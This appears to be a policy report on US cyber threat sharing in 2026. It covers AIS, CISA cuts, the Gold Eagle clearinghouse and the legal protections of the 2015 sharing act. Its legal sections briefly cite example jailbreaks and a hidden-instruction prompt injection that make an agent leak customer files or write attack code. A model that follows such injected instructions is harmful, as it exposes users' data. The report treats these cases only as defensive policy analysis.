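The NSA issued its statement during a dispute over research into cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. News reports had described AI companies pausing such research under pressure from the agency. According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), Reuters had also reported that the NSA was considering several restrictions. Researchers might need government clearances for sensitive work, companies might have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in codes, and the NSA might get the first look at any important code-breaking result. The agency denied that it was slowing down technology but, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026),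 did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

Both accounts could be true, since the NSA can help a company keep out spies while pressing it to stop some of its research. That makes the agency an awkward partner for sharing threats. Its director also decides which models count as covered frontier models, so a company that asks the NSA for help with a model's dangerous ability might give the agency grounds for new limits.

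Cryptography adds a conflict of interest. The NSA needs strong codes to protect American secrets, but it can also use weak ones to read other countries' messages. If it saw a newly discovered weakness first, it would have a reason to delay the public warning. The proposed rules might still be justified, because publishing a method for breaking a widely used code could do enormous damage. A company would have more reason to cooperate if someone other than the NSA decided how long a discovery stayed secret.

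### What happened to Automated Indicator Sharing

The United States has already tried a large government exchange for ordinary cyber threats. CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016, after the 2015 sharing act required such a system. It is free to use. Participants' computers send in indicators, such as the address of a server that controls malicious software, and the system passes them to the other participants in real time. The inspector general of Homeland Security has reviewed it several times, and its figures show how unstable the exchange has been:

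| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Sharing collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency, which had supplied about 9 million indicators, stopped sharing them over security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. The inspector general did not name the agency or specify the concerns.

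The recovery in 2024 was just as fragile because it depended on one cybersecurity company. The company joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million, roughly an eighth of the 2020 figure. The 2024 total of 10.3 million probably overstates the number of distinct threats, because it adds the two collections together and the company put more than 4 million indicators into each, presumably the same ones.

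The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA's failure to recruit and keep them. CISA had no outreach strategy, and The Record reports that one major organisation learned of AIS only through its own research. In May 2022 CISA stopped promoting AIS without explaining why. The inspector general tried to interview its senior leaders about the decision but did not succeed. Participation had already halved between 2020 and 2021, however, so something other than that decision must have driven many participants away.

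Poor information quality may be part of the explanation. An earlier review, DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed Improve Information Sharing under Cybersecurity Act 2015*, found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. CISA officials later told the inspector general that participants had more trouble picking out the indicators relevant to their sector than handling the volume. Many security products also did not fully support the data format that AIS uses. Some federal agencies were reluctant to share with companies, or did not want to use staff time to prepare their data for outsiders. CISA has since added a score to each indicator so that participants can filter out the doubtful ones.

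The participants the inspector general interviewed found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 it approached gave any feedback, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. The participant count understates the system's reach, because a sector centre counts once even if it passes indicators to hundreds of members. Running AIS costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant. That could be good value if the indicators stop serious attacks, but the inspector general's figures cover only what was shared, so they don't show whether it prevented any.

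An AI centre would probably also depend on a few contributors, and could do little about it because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, whereas AIS could in principle recruit thousands. Its work would also be harder to automate. A computer can add a hostile address to a blocklist by itself, but a person has to work out why a jailbreak succeeds and which other models it might affect. The centre should therefore measure how often its warnings lead to a fix, since counting the items shared would have made 2024 look like one of the best years in AIS's history.

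### A smaller CISA

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025. By the spring of 2026 that number had fallen 28% to 2,389, according to MeriTalk. The cuts reached the people an AI centre would need most. The agency lost key AI security experts, as Cybersecurity Dive reported in June, and closed offices that had managed partnerships with states, businesses and foreign allies.

An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with. CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, and it did not get early access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did. Andersen, by then the agency's acting director, said in June that CISA was ready for the work the new executive order had given it. By the autumn, CISA was missing from public discussion of the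 president's AI task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts warned the task force could struggle to work with the operators of power, water and other essential services without CISA.

Some people still want CISA to lead. In August 2026 the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA responsible for its cybersecurity. AI companies would qualify for federal help that is often free, including real-time threat intelligence. CISA already manages eight sectors and has experience with problems that cross between them. But Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicted a fight over who would lead (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles under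 the Trump administration.

The administration now plans to rebuild CISA, but its plans conflict. Andersen announced more than 300 new posts in March 2026, and in June the homeland security secretary pledged to rehire 600 people, according to *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Secretary Mullin's Pledge* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. But the 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 posts, according to a letter from House Democrats published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). The secretary expected rebuilding to take about a year or longer after the Senate confirmed a new director. President Trump did not nominate one until November 2026, so CISA is unlikely to be rebuilt before the end of 2027.

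New staff may not have the right skills either. CISA is recruiting generalists because its resources are limited, and Andersen wants people who can move between problems from day to day (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). That is sensible for an agency that has to help every sector with fewer people, but analysing an attack on a language model takes a specialist, and AI companies compete for the same specialists with much higher pay.

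More staff alone would not be enough, since AIS had lost half its participants and JCDC had drawn complaints before the cuts began. Officials could avoid some of the risk of federal cuts by letting companies run the AI-ISAC and pay for it, with CISA as one participant. The states' own sharing centre lost its federal funding but has kept going, according to *'It's not over'* (2026) by CIS, the non-profit that runs it. A centre funded by companies, however, would depend on the same few AI developers for both money and information.

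## How does the Gold Eagle clearinghouse handle software flaws found by AI?

The planned AI-ISAC has stalled, but in July 2026 the government opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws in ordinary software. Officials want it to help get them fixed before attackers use them.

### More flaws than people can fix

AI has made software flaws easier to find, but someone still has to confirm each one, write a patch and get users to install it. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling flaw reports, cites Anthropic's public tally of the flaws it has reported to software developers. Of nearly 1,600 valid flaws, only 97, or about 6%, had a patch. Moussouris also complains that the tally had been stuck at a lower number since 22 May, so the figure is only a rough guide.

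The shortage of people is worst in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Banks, hospitals and power grids depend on it, but many of the people who maintain it are volunteers. By March 2026, AI-generated reports were flooding maintainers. That month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million to improve open-source security, according to Techzine's *Linux Foundation receives $12.5 million for open source security*. That did not end the shortage. *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026), from the CVE Program, which gives each publicly known flaw a standard number, records that people at the program's July conference were still asking companies that rely on open-source code for money, expertise and patches.

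Attackers need much less time, because they can use AI to write an exploit (a working attack on a particular flaw) within minutes of the flaw's discovery, according to an August article in Cybersecurity Dive. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. That average presumably covers only exploited flaws, so it doesn't show how long an ordinary patch takes.

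A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. SecurityWeek reports that attackers use AI to work out what the new code repairs, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Writing patches faster therefore helps only if users also install them faster.

### Who runs Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, with voluntary help from AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse must coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't all scan the same software. It must also find and validate flaws, decide which to fix first, and coordinate the distribution of patches. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said it had already started taking in and ranking flaws.

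The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. This may be partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model. CISA helps run Gold Eagle and connects it to its own programme for coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The Department of War's role is less clear. Under the White House order, the Treasury must consult the department's NSA, and the launch statement names the department as a partner without listing its tasks. The government did not specify at the launch which agency would handle daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*. The launch statement refers to the government's "existing authorities and resources", which suggests that the project came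 with no new money.

Gold Eagle was built around VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a website where the finder of a flaw, the software's maker and a coordinator can discuss the flaw in private. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has hosted VINCE since 2020, with CISA as sponsor. On 17 September 2026 CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). People can still send reports to the Center through the old site. But anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use the new one since 17 November, according to a notice on the Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. Neither French nor Poireault (2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*) mentions how Gold Eagle connects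 to VINCE-NT.

### One flaw from discovery to patch

Suppose a researcher uses an AI model to search an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. The model finds a flaw that lets an attacker take over a computer with a specially made file. Hospitals and banks use dozens of products that contain the library.

Ideally, the researcher would have checked beforehand whether anyone else was searching the same code. The White House says Gold Eagle has begun coordinating scans, but it has not explained how a participant would claim a target or look one up.

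Intake is the best-documented step. The Center's form covers the product and version, a technical description of the flaw, what an attacker would need to exploit it, and the tools the researcher used to find it. Researchers can use a pseudonym or stay anonymous, though CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymity limits their part in later discussions.

Accounts differ on whether reports go first to VINCE or to Gold Eagle. Steptoe, a law firm, writes in *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* that reports enter VINCE and then go to Gold Eagle for sorting. In CISA's August description, Gold Eagle does the first sorting and opens a VINCE case for each report that qualifies, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Both accounts could be right if Gold Eagle accepts large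 batches of AI findings directly. CISA has told people with "traditional" reports to keep using VINCE, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

Someone then has to validate the flaw, because a model may describe a bug that doesn't exist or that no attacker could reach. Other teams may have found the same flaw and described it differently, so the clearinghouse has to recognise duplicates. If it mistakes two separate flaws for one, the second may never reach the maintainer. A White House official told reporters in July that validation was under way, and CISA lists both validation and deduplication among Gold Eagle's functions. Neither the White House nor CISA has published a method or an error rate.

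The government has announced that Gold Eagle will rank flaws, but not how. CISA's instructions to federal agencies give some idea, since they prioritise demonstrable risk and how easily attackers could exploit a flaw. Moussouris objects that at least two of the four criteria in those instructions depend on the organisation, so a hospital and a bank may need to install the same patches in a different order. A central ranking is probably more useful to the library's maintainer, who must decide which flaw to repair first.

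The next step, telling the maintainer, follows CISA's existing disclosure process. A coordinator opens a private case and can bring in the companies whose products contain the library. It is unclear what Gold Eagle adds to this process. According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), the government had not disclosed by the end of July how long findings would stay among participants, or whether a software company could warn its own customers in the meantime.

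The maintainer would normally write the patch. The White House official said engineers from government and industry were helping to fix flaws, but gave no examples. Gold Eagle's staff were still building a system to send information about flaws to the people who needed it without leaking it to attackers. Once the patch is written, the hospitals and banks have to install it. Mayer Brown found no public commitment from software makers to write patches or from infrastructure operators to install them.

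### Why the queue can keep growing

An invented example shows how such a system could fall behind on coordinating cases. Suppose a clearinghouse receives 1,000 reports a day. After it removes duplicates, 400 are left, and 280 of those are valid. Its 60 analysts each work eight hours a day and take four hours to coordinate a case, so they can handle 120 cases a day. The backlog grows by 160 cases a day. After 30 days it reaches 4,800, and a report that joins the queue then will wait 40 days.

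This assumes that software does all the filtering. If the analysts filtered by hand at 12 minutes a report, it would take 200 of their 480 hours and leave time for only 70 cases. The table compares this with some possible improvements.

| Arrangement | Cases analysts handle per day | Daily growth of backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts filter reports by hand | 70 | 210 |
| Software filters the reports | 120 | 160 |
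| Software filters, and there are twice as many analysts | 240 | 40 |
| Software filters, and 160 simple cases go straight to maintainers | 120 | 0 |

Better filtering helps a lot at first, but even a perfect filter leaves 280 valid flaws a day. The clearinghouse would need 140 analysts to keep up with them, and more to clear the existing backlog. Ranking can make the queue less dangerous without shortening it. If 28 of the day's valid flaws are urgent and the ranking is right, analysts can handle all 28 the same day.

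Sending simple cases straight to maintainers stops the backlog in the clearinghouse and makes sense when a flaw affects only one project. But the clearinghouse should filter the reports first. If researchers bypassed it altogether, maintainers would have to read about 570 unfiltered reports to find the 160 valid flaws.

Suppose maintainers, too, have a limit and can fix only 100 flaws a day. With 60 analysts, 160 flaws a day pile up at the clearinghouse and another 20 pile up with the maintainers. With 140 analysts, all 180 pile up with the maintainers, and no more flaws get fixed than before. The figures from Anthropic's tally suggest that real maintainers are in a similar position, so funding them may do more good than enlarging the clearinghouse.

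### The dispute over whether to build it

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive interviewed security specialists who disagreed about Gold Eagle's value. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for the government to intervene because companies were already "doing a great job". He would have preferred to rebuild CISA, since Congress had made it responsible for raising awareness of vulnerabilities. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also questioned why the government had not put more resources into existing bodies.

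Only a small share of the flaws in Anthropic's tally have been patched, so it is hard to agree that the private sector has the problem under control. That doesn't prove a new clearinghouse was the right solution. Ringler's alternative would also have avoided having to decide again who reports what to whom.

Moussouris criticised the choice of the Treasury, which had no experience coordinating disclosures and lacked the trust that researchers had built with the CERT Coordination Center over decades. Trust is important because reporting is voluntary, and a researcher who doubts the clearinghouse can write to the maintainer instead. These shortcomings may matter less if the Treasury only supervises and researchers deal with CISA, whose staff they already know.

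She also worried in August that the Center had too few analysts for a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. CISA has since taken over management of its own cases, which moves much of the problem to an agency that is also short of staff. CISA expects automation in VINCE-NT to save work, but when French asked how the automation worked and what made the system more secure, the agency did not reply in time for publication.

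A database of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to criminals and foreign spies, because anyone who broke into it could learn about weaknesses in hundreds of products at once. Moussouris points out that access keys for CISA's cloud accounts had been in a public code repository for six months. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reports a November incident at the Treasury's financial crimes unit, though nothing published connects it with Gold Eagle. An attacker could gain more if the queue is long. A flaw that stays in the database for two days is worth little, but the clearinghouse in the example would be holding thousands after a month.

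Some of the critics saw possible benefits. Moussouris thought that checking reports and removing duplicates before they reached maintainers would be valuable if the government did it well. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, considered the worry about false reports "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from a model's mistakes. Moussouris and Lorenc may have different reporters in mind. A large company with the best models can check its own findings, but maintainers also hear from amateurs who paste in whatever a chatbot has told them.

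Moussouris was more doubtful about coordinating scans. Researchers around the world will keep searching whatever they like, so Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate work only among its participants. She thought the government could at least stop its own agencies from scanning the same software.

The specialists were most positive about publicizing patches. Lorenc called telling people about a flaw and how to respond "a really important role for the government". Agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, and can suggest other protections when an operator can't patch an old industrial system. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expects the most benefit for local governments and other small operators that can't track new flaws themselves, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. This is a good argument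 for public involvement, because a private vendor has little reason to warn a small town that isn't its customer.

The clearinghouse depends on companies agreeing to report the flaws they find. The government did not name the participants at the launch, although Anthropic had said it would take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A company may be reluctant to tell the government about a flaw it hasn't fixed, especially if its legal protection is unclear. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

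### Athena, Akrites and Lightwell

Companies announced three schemes of their own in the weeks before Gold Eagle's launch. These schemes overlap with Gold Eagle and with each other, but they work differently.

| Scheme | Who runs it | Known participants | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | Chainguard | Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others | No membership fee reported |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | 19 founding supporters, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Members give staff and money, and a Linux Foundation fund provided the first grant |
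| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | None named in reports | Customers buy the fixes |

Athena pools undisclosed flaws found by its members, including some found through Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar scheme. It removes duplicates and coordinates repairs. Before a flaw is disclosed, Chainguard supplies protected versions of the software through its own library service, according to Particle News' *Athena Coalition Launches to Fix AI-Found Open Source Flaws Before Exploits*. If nobody can produce a clean patch quickly, other members can block attacks in transit. Users of Chainguard's versions may therefore be safe before everyone else, so the company has a commercial reason to run the scheme as well as a public-spirited one.

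Akrites is closer to a shared emergency team. According to the Linux Foundation, Akrites members provide engineers who handle reports through a single disclosure process. The team would also act as "maintainer of last resort" for important abandoned packages, SecurityBrief US reports. Of the three schemes, Akrites deals most directly with the shortage of people who can write patches.

Some open-source developers distrust Akrites. Eli Schwartz had heard that it would publish its own fixed version of any project that didn't repair its software fast enough. Wheeler (2026), in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, replied that according to the announcement, fixes go back to the original projects. Perez (2026), in the same discussion, quotes Schwartz as saying he had also heard that members could pay their dues in computing credits. If that is true, an AI company could pay part of its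 dues in credits that cost it less than cash, and maintainers would get more AI analysis when they are already short of time to act on it.

Lightwell has the simplest model. Moussouris says it "sells the fix". Because customers pay, IBM and Red Hat have a steady reason to write patches, including dull ones that volunteers avoid, but they will tend to patch the software those customers use.

None of the three appears to have published how many flaws it has fixed or how quickly. Akrites has had little time to do so, since it was due to go live only in September, according to a story that Poireault links to. Results will also be hard to compare because JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and Chainguard support both Athena and Akrites, so the two schemes could count the same repair. Lorenc expects the organisers to agree on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Until they do, a researcher who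 finds a flaw may have to choose among four organisations as well as the maintainer.

### Results since the launch

Gold Eagle does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. The July announcement did not include the number of reports, and CISA's August description covered the system's purpose but not its results. No maintainer or company seems to have publicly credited it with a particular patch. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it could publish totals and repair times without helping attackers.

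CISA has changed other parts of its work on vulnerabilities. *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026) reports that in September the agency ended its weekly list of new flaws and turned to helping organisations decide which ones matter. That makes sense when there are too many flaws for anyone to read about, but it increases reliance on a ranking that outsiders can't yet check.

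Moussouris advised the government to record repair rates, patching times and how often flaws recurred before the clearinghouse started, because otherwise nobody would know whether it had helped. The government has published no such baseline. CISA could still reconstruct part of one, since the old VINCE site holds cases going back to 2020 and the new one produces more detailed statistics. Simply comparing results from before and after the launch would be misleading, because AI has changed how many flaws people report and how fast attackers exploit them. A better test would compare flaws that went through Gold Eagle with similar ones that researchers reported directly to maintainers in the same months.

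## What legal protection do companies have when they share?

Gold Eagle and the other exchanges depend on companies volunteering information that someone could later use against them. In the United States, the main legal protection for these companies is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the "2015 sharing act"). It works well for reports of ordinary hacking, but Congress wrote it before modern language models existed and has let it lapse twice since September 2025.

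### What company lawyers worry about

Suppose an AI developer discovers that a hidden instruction can make its agent send customers' files to a stranger. It wants to warn CISA and its rivals before it has a complete fix. Its lawyers would see several risks:

- A business partner could sue because the warning broke a confidentiality agreement, or shareholders could sue if the news lowered the share price.
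- A competition authority could treat regular talks between rivals as collusion.
- The technical details could give away a trade secret.
- A regulator could use the warning to start an enforcement case.
- A journalist or competitor could get the warning from CISA under freedom-of-information law.

Companies had similar worries before 2015, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). The paper uses the ILOVEYOU virus of May 2000 as an example of the harm that can result when threat information isn't shared. A sharing group for financial firms knew about the virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the responsible agencies. The virus reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices. However, CNAS does not show that legal worries stopped the group from alerting the agencies.

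### What the 2015 sharing act covers

The act protects two kinds of information. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) explains both with examples.

A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" features of an attack or weakness. These include an attacker's scouting of a network, a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is a technique, device or other step that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a firewall rule that blocks hostile traffic. The term excludes counter-attacks that damage or break into someone else's system without permission.

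The company must also share for a "cybersecurity purpose", which means protecting an information system, or the information on it, from a threat or vulnerability. If it meets these conditions, the act deals with each of the lawyers' worries:

| Risk | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss claims against a private company for sharing or receiving the information | Reports to the government usually have to go through the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) |
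| Competition law | Rivals may exchange the information and help each other deal with a threat | Companies can't use the exemption as cover for collusion |
| Trade secrets | A company that informs the government keeps its trade secret rights and legal privilege | This provision does not cover information given to rivals |
| Regulators | Federal, state and local authorities may not use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | They may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules |
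| Freedom-of-information requests | Agencies must withhold the information | A criminal prosecution may still require its disclosure |

The act's protection from lawsuits, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, covers only claims about the sharing itself. A customer whose files the agent leaked could still sue over the leak. The act also creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning from someone else. A voluntary report does not satisfy any separate legal duty to report an incident.

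Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove, by hand or with software, any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. When sharing a fraudulent email, for example, the company may include the sender's address, which helps others block the attack, but would usually have to delete the recipients' names. It doesn't have to remove personal details that it doesn't know are there.

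This duty is harder to meet with AI because a conversation with a chatbot may include the user's illness or a colleague's name, while a network address reveals little about anyone. DHS and DOJ advise particular care with messages that users write. They also warn that the entire contents of a hacked computer would probably fall outside the act, as might network logs that a company hands over in bulk. A developer would therefore be safer sharing only the prompt that caused the trouble than a month of chat records.

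### Why it matters who receives the report

The act can protect companies from lawsuits when they share with each other or with a sector centre. To be protected when they share with the government, they normally have to use the DHS channel, which CISA runs through its automated system, web forms and email. There are two exceptions. A company may discuss an indicator with another agency if it has already shared that indicator properly, and a regulated company may write to its own regulator about a threat.

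If a company sends an indicator directly to an agency other than DHS, it loses the protection from lawsuits, even if that agency immediately forwards the indicator to DHS. The company keeps the other protections.

AI developers often deal most closely with CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, but a developer that emailed CAISI about a serious flaw would have less protection than one that sent the same text to CISA. The president could fix this without a new law, because the act lets him designate another agency to run a second channel after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Commerce and the Treasury would be eligible. The act rules out the Defense Department, including the NSA.

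The act authorises companies to share with the federal government and with "non-Federal entities", but the latter term excludes foreign powers under definitions elsewhere in the U.S. Code. An American developer that sends a jailbreak to UK AISI therefore probably has to rely on its agreement with the institute for legal protection.

When Gold Eagle launched, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that a report sent through a university-run platform might not count as sharing with the federal government. CISA now hosts its own system, VINCE-NT, so reports sent there should be more likely to be protected. Protection is less clear for a company that sends a large batch of AI findings directly to Gold Eagle, because the Treasury houses the clearinghouse.

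*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, recommends checking whether the terms for taking part in Gold Eagle offer protection where the act does not. Such terms could require the parties to keep information secret, but they couldn't stop an outsider from suing. Another law firm, K&L Gates, points to the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which shields approved submissions from public release and regulatory use.

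Independent researchers who report flaws have weaker protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. But any administration can change this policy, and it does not stop companies from suing researchers or states from prosecuting them under state law.

### A hostile address, a jailbreak and a biological danger

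The act's reach is easiest to see by applying it to three reports that an AI developer might want to make.

The first item, the internet address of a computer that keeps attacking the developer's servers, is plainly an indicator. DHS and DOJ give the similar example of a newspaper that shares the addresses of machines flooding its website with traffic. If the developer uses CISA's form and removes irrelevant personal details, it gets every protection in the table.

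A jailbreak is harder to classify, and whether it qualifies probably depends on what it does. One that makes an agent reveal a customer's files threatens the confidentiality of information on a computer system, which is the sort of harm the act was written to address. One that gets a model to write working attack code may also qualify, because the code threatens other people's systems.

Suppose a jailbreak gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison. A lawyer could argue that the jailbreak is a "method of defeating a security control" because it gets past the model's safeguards. But the U.S. Code defines a cybersecurity threat as an action that may harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. This jailbreak endangers people who might be poisoned, but the system keeps running and no data leaks. The definition also excludes an action that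 only breaks a consumer product's terms of service, and an opponent could describe many jailbreaks that way.

Official guidance does little to settle this. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) applies the same definitions to AI but does not work through a case like this one. CNAS found that DHS's November 2025 update to its guidance on the act does not mention AI. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, sees a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them.

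The third report is a test result showing that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The act almost certainly does not cover this, because nobody has attacked a computer and the developer would be sharing the result to protect people from disease. One clause mentions weapons of mass destruction, but it only concerns what agencies may do with indicators they already have, and it does not make a finding about biology count as an indicator. For example, if a company reported a hacker's address and officials linked it to a planned biological attack, they could use the report to stop the attack.

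The developer can still share the result legally. It can make a confidentiality agreement with CAISI, and freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and classified material. But an agency would have to show that one of those exemptions applied, whereas the act requires it to withhold an indicator. The developer would also have no special protection from lawsuits or competition claims. The act therefore fully protects a report of routine hacking but gives almost no protection to a warning that could matter far more.

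### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress originally set the act to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November that year and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026, and a law approved on 2 September moved the expiration date to 11 December.

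On 8 December, three days before that deadline, House leaders introduced a spending bill that would extend the act again, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). The bill would fund the government until 19 March 2027. As of 8 December, the act was still in force, but Congress had not passed the extension.

A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal, but new sharing loses the act's protection. The U.S. Code keeps the protections in place for anything done before the expiry date. During the first lapse, companies also lost the act's explicit authority to monitor networks and run defensive measures on them, as Mayer Brown (2025) noted.

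It is hard to tell how much damage the lapses did. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's estimate that an expiry could reduce the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. Both could be right, because the act had been in force for most of that time, and a few weeks without it may not make companies cancel arrangements they have used for years. Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That would hurt AI more than banking, since many AI exchanges are new.

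Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long renewal over an issue that has little to do with AI. He will only accept one that bans federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration wants a simple extension. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups also want one, and that they asked Congress on 1 November to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill includes a ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not.

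The prospects for an extension should improve in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak reports that Senator Maggie Hassan is expected to lead the committee, and she has co-sponsored a ten-year extension without changes.

On 12 November 2026, members of the president's AI task force considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters. They did not announce a new rule or protection. The administration could promise that its own agencies would not punish companies for what they report, but only Congress could give companies general immunity from private lawsuits.

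### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 sharing act is best suited to technical data that a company can put in a form or an email. Executives and officials also need to discuss less structured matters, such as which power stations would be hardest to restart after an attack. For years they did this in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a set of government and industry groups under DHS. Legal protection let participants discuss incidents with less fear of competition claims or regulators.

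DHS ended CIPAC in 2025 and replaced it about 15 months later, in the summer of 2026, with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council. Three cover a single sector, a region, or a problem that affects several sectors. The fourth is for industries that do not fit the traditional sectors, and could suit AI developers. DHS has authorised ANCHOR-CI for two years and can extend it.

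The new charter leaves out CIPAC's liability protection, the feature that industry valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, argues that the government must deal with the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents. He has an interest in this because his members would benefit, but his complaint is specific and understandable. A company lawyer can approve a written list of hostile addresses in advance, but not what an executive might say in a two-hour meeting.

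Companies can recover part of the protection by sending CISA the technical details first and then discussing them with officials, since the 2015 act covers follow-up communications about an indicator. But the protection from lawsuits applies only to the indicators and defensive measures they discuss, so an executive who admitted that the company had delayed a repair to save money would be taking a risk.

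### What competition law allows rivals to do

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rivals from agreeing to limit competition. They may still talk to each other, and exchanging technical warnings is usually safe. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, reaffirming advice the Justice Department had given in 2000. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added a formal exemption.

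Companies would therefore still have some reassurance if the act lapsed again, though an agency statement is weaker than a law and does not bind a private company that sues. Both the statement and the exemption cover only cybersecurity, so for a warning about biology, Frontier Model Forum members have to rely on general antitrust principles and their own rules about confidentiality and permitted uses.

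The legal risk grows as companies move from sharing facts to making decisions together. If one developer tells another that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards, customers lose nothing. Developing a common safety test is also fairly safe, as long as each company decides for itself what to do with the results. The risk is greater if three developers agree that none of them will release a model above a certain score until all three have better safeguards. That might be the most useful safety agreement they could make, but it would also be an agreement between competitors to keep products off the market. Neither the 2014 statement nor the exemption for exchanging indicators was designed to protect such an agreement.

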